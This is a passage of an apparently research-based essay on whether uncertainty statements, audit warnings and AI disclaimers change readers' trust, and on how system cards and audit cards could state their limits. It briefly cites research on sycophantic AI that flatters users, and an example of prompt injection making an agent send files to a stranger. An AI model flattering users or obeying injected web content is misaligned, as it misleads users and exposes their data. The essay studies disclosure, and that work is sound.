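Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect on trust depends heavily on the wording. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the number. Another also saw a range, which was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 in the unemployment text. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then gave ratings on a seven-point scale.

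| | Number only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In four experiments on communicating uncertainty about a number, giving a range lowered people's trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. Giving a range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as more uncertain.

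Van der Bles and her colleagues ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone, and others saw it with the range 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found that including a range with a statistic reduced trust only slightly. In one study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that including a range with a forecast also reduced trust only slightly.

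This evidence suggests that Anthropic's rating of one risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty" reduces readers' trust more than a range would. A developer could give a range instead and probably lose very little trust.

However, the width of a range hardly affected readers. In the second experiment, the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, but it did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain, and trust changed only slightly. A developer might therefore publish a range too wide to be useful and still keep most of its readers' trust. The participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide, and professional readers may do better.

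A more serious obstacle to applying these results is that a scope statement expresses a different kind of uncertainty. Van der Bles and her colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty about a number from indirect uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it, which people usually express as a list of caveats. For example, "Between 1% and 3% of attacks succeed" expresses direct uncertainty, while "We tested only in English" expresses indirect uncertainty because it doesn't indicate how much worse the results would be in Spanish. Their experiments tested direct uncertainty, and they called for research on the indirect kind.

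### Warnings in audit reports

Financial auditors are a closer comparison, because professionals read their reports. Under a rule that first took effect in 2019, American auditors must list "critical audit matters", the parts of the accounts that were especially hard to judge. UT Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes studies in which Steven Kachelmeier and two colleagues showed mock audit reports to practising attorneys, financial analysts and investors. When the auditor had called a matter critical, readers had less confidence in that part of the accounts but the same confidence in the accounts overall. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues conclude in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (2020) that such disclosures warn people about possible misstatements.

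The first reaction is what anyone writing a scope statement would hope for, but the second is a little worrying. Suppose a set of accounts has ten parts, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error. If a warning raises the chance for one part to 10%, the chance of at least one serious error in the set rises from about 10% to about 18%. Readers whose overall confidence stayed the same may not have worked out what the warning implies for the whole set, although some may have assumed from the start that a few parts would be difficult.

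Warnings can also draw readers' attention away from other information. Eye-tracking shows that when an auditor's report flags a critical matter, readers turn sooner to the notes about it in the accounts and spend relatively more time on them. But when the report lists several such matters, readers pay less attention to the rest of the accounts. A long list of exclusions could similarly distract people from the evidence for the remaining claims.

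Reactions in real markets are harder to interpret. The American Accounting Association's *Unveiling the Impact of the U.S. Critical Audit Matter Disclosure Requirement* summarises research by Burke and others that found the requirement had a limited impact. *Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024) describes research by Klevak, Livnat, Pei and Suslava on the first disclosures, made between July 2019 and May 2020. Companies with more extensive disclosures had lower returns, more volatile share prices and more disagreement among analysts. But riskier companies probably give auditors more to write about, so the disclosures may not have caused these differences. Burke's team compared changes over time at companies that were and were not affected by the requirement, which makes its result more convincing.

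The comparison with audit reports is imperfect, because an auditor has at least examined a critical matter, while a developer may not have examined an excluded threat at all. Investors can also compare thousands of audit reports in a standard format. System cards have no standard format, so a buyer may not know where to find the exclusions or which ones are unusual.

### Disclaimers on AI advice

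Experiments on AI have mostly tested short warnings to ordinary users. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, health or AI. The passages had no disclaimer, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, or one in a banner at the top. Readers then rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

| Disclaimer | Average rated influence |
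| --- | --- |
| Plain type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| None | 3.12 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The question does not seem to have worked, since people in the last row reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that did not exist. Todkar also found that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. Research on two-sided messages makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from written comments, which don't show how common the reaction is.

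*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) more directly measured how labels affect users of sycophantic AI, which flatters people or agrees with them too readily. The warning labels changed how people saw the AI, except for one that only told them they were dealing with an AI. None of the labels made people less susceptible to the AI's advice.

The paper suggests some reasons. A general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A label may also make users think they understand the system when they don't, and earlier research found that this false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more. Someone who approves software for a living might be less prone to thinking they are immune to a bias, but could easily overestimate how well they understand the system,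 especially after reading a long technical document.

### Position, specificity and consequences

An exclusion on page 180 of a system card will have little effect on a busy buyer, who probably won't see it. But prominence is not enough. In Cain's first experiment, estimators did not discount the advice enough even though the disclosure was in bold type directly under it. A sensible place for an exclusion is next to the claim it limits, so that anyone copying the claim into a questionnaire would at least have to delete the exclusion deliberately.

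The evidence on specific wording is mixed. Readers became more cautious about a difficult area when auditors named it, while general labels on sycophantic AI did not reduce its influence. But specific warnings failed in an experiment described in Cain's dissertation. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read only that the source may have wanted to influence them, or that the number was random. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

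The contrast may arise from what readers can do with the information. A student who knows that a number is too high still does not know the right number, while an analyst who knows that the value of one subsidiary is doubtful can study that part of the accounts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", from descriptions of how accurate an AI is in a particular context. A good scope statement is the second kind, so it gives a deployer something to check.

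There is less evidence on how readers respond when a stated limit names a consequence. Jarvinen, Myllymaki and colleagues tracked the eyes of professional loan officers as they read company accounts. The officers paid significantly more attention to the audit report when it contained a going-concern warning, which means the auditor doubts whether the company can stay in business. That consequence matters to lenders. But a report with such a warning also differs from an ordinary audit report in many other ways, and paying more attention to it does not necessarily lead an officer to refuse a loan.

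A developer could replace "prompt injection is out of scope" with "a web page could make this agent send your files to a stranger, and we do not protect against this". The second version is clearer and probably better, but none of these experiments measured the effect of such a change on its own.

### The missing experiment on system cards

No published experiment appears to have compared what people do after reading a system card with and without its scope statement. Researchers studying similar documents have mostly asked whether people find them useful. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a user study with developers, compliance experts and members of the public. One compliance expert found the card helpful but wanted more guidance on complex parts of the system, and another thought some of its explanations were too brief.

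*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format with two versions of the same test records, one for researchers and one for regulators and other non-technical readers. The second version states gaps in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who tried the format generally liked it, but its designers have not yet tested its usability systematically.

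*MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a card for language models in fields such as law, but acknowledges that attorneys and advocates, whom these systems are meant to help, cannot easily use the card to judge whether a system is ready. They would need a summary with something like a model card's sections on intended and out-of-scope uses.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give people who buy software for hospitals or banks one of three versions of a card. One version would omit a threat, another would say in a separate section that the main claim doesn't cover it, and the last would say so next to the claim, with a consequence and a remedy. The researchers would then count how many buyers asked the supplier about the threat or chose a safer setting. About 90 people per version would usually be enough to detect an increase from 30% to 50%. They should also ask how much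 each buyer trusted the developer, since the earlier experiments suggest that trust and behaviour can change separately.

### Audit cards

Outside reviewers also have limits to report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for developers and outsiders who publish AI evaluations. It covers who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. For each topic, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of an existing report.

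Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Item | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review of the work | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
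| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment | 0.15 |

Evaluators were fairly willing to discuss the limits of their tests but rarely those of their own position. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only 3 gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these tended to be about people hired as a human comparison for the model rather than the evaluators. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. Developers' scope statements often have the same gap. The scores are coarse and predate the 2026 agreements in which several evaluators won the right to report restrictions on their work.

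A high score means a report is informative, not that the evaluation was good. For example, a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work would get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues also note that outsiders may be unable to verify what evaluators disclose, and that filling in a card takes time that small organisations may not have.

Staufer and colleagues did not test audit cards on readers. The coin-jar experiments suggest that readers who learn that a developer paid an evaluator will discount the findings, but perhaps not by the right amount. An audit card would probably be most useful to specialists, who can work out what an evaluator with two weeks and no access to internal records would have missed. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed about evaluation reporting said reports leave out details about the evaluators for reasons such as lack of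 time or a belief that the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. Others said policymakers lack the time and technical background to read the reports in depth, so a card for policymakers would need to put the main restrictions in its first few lines.
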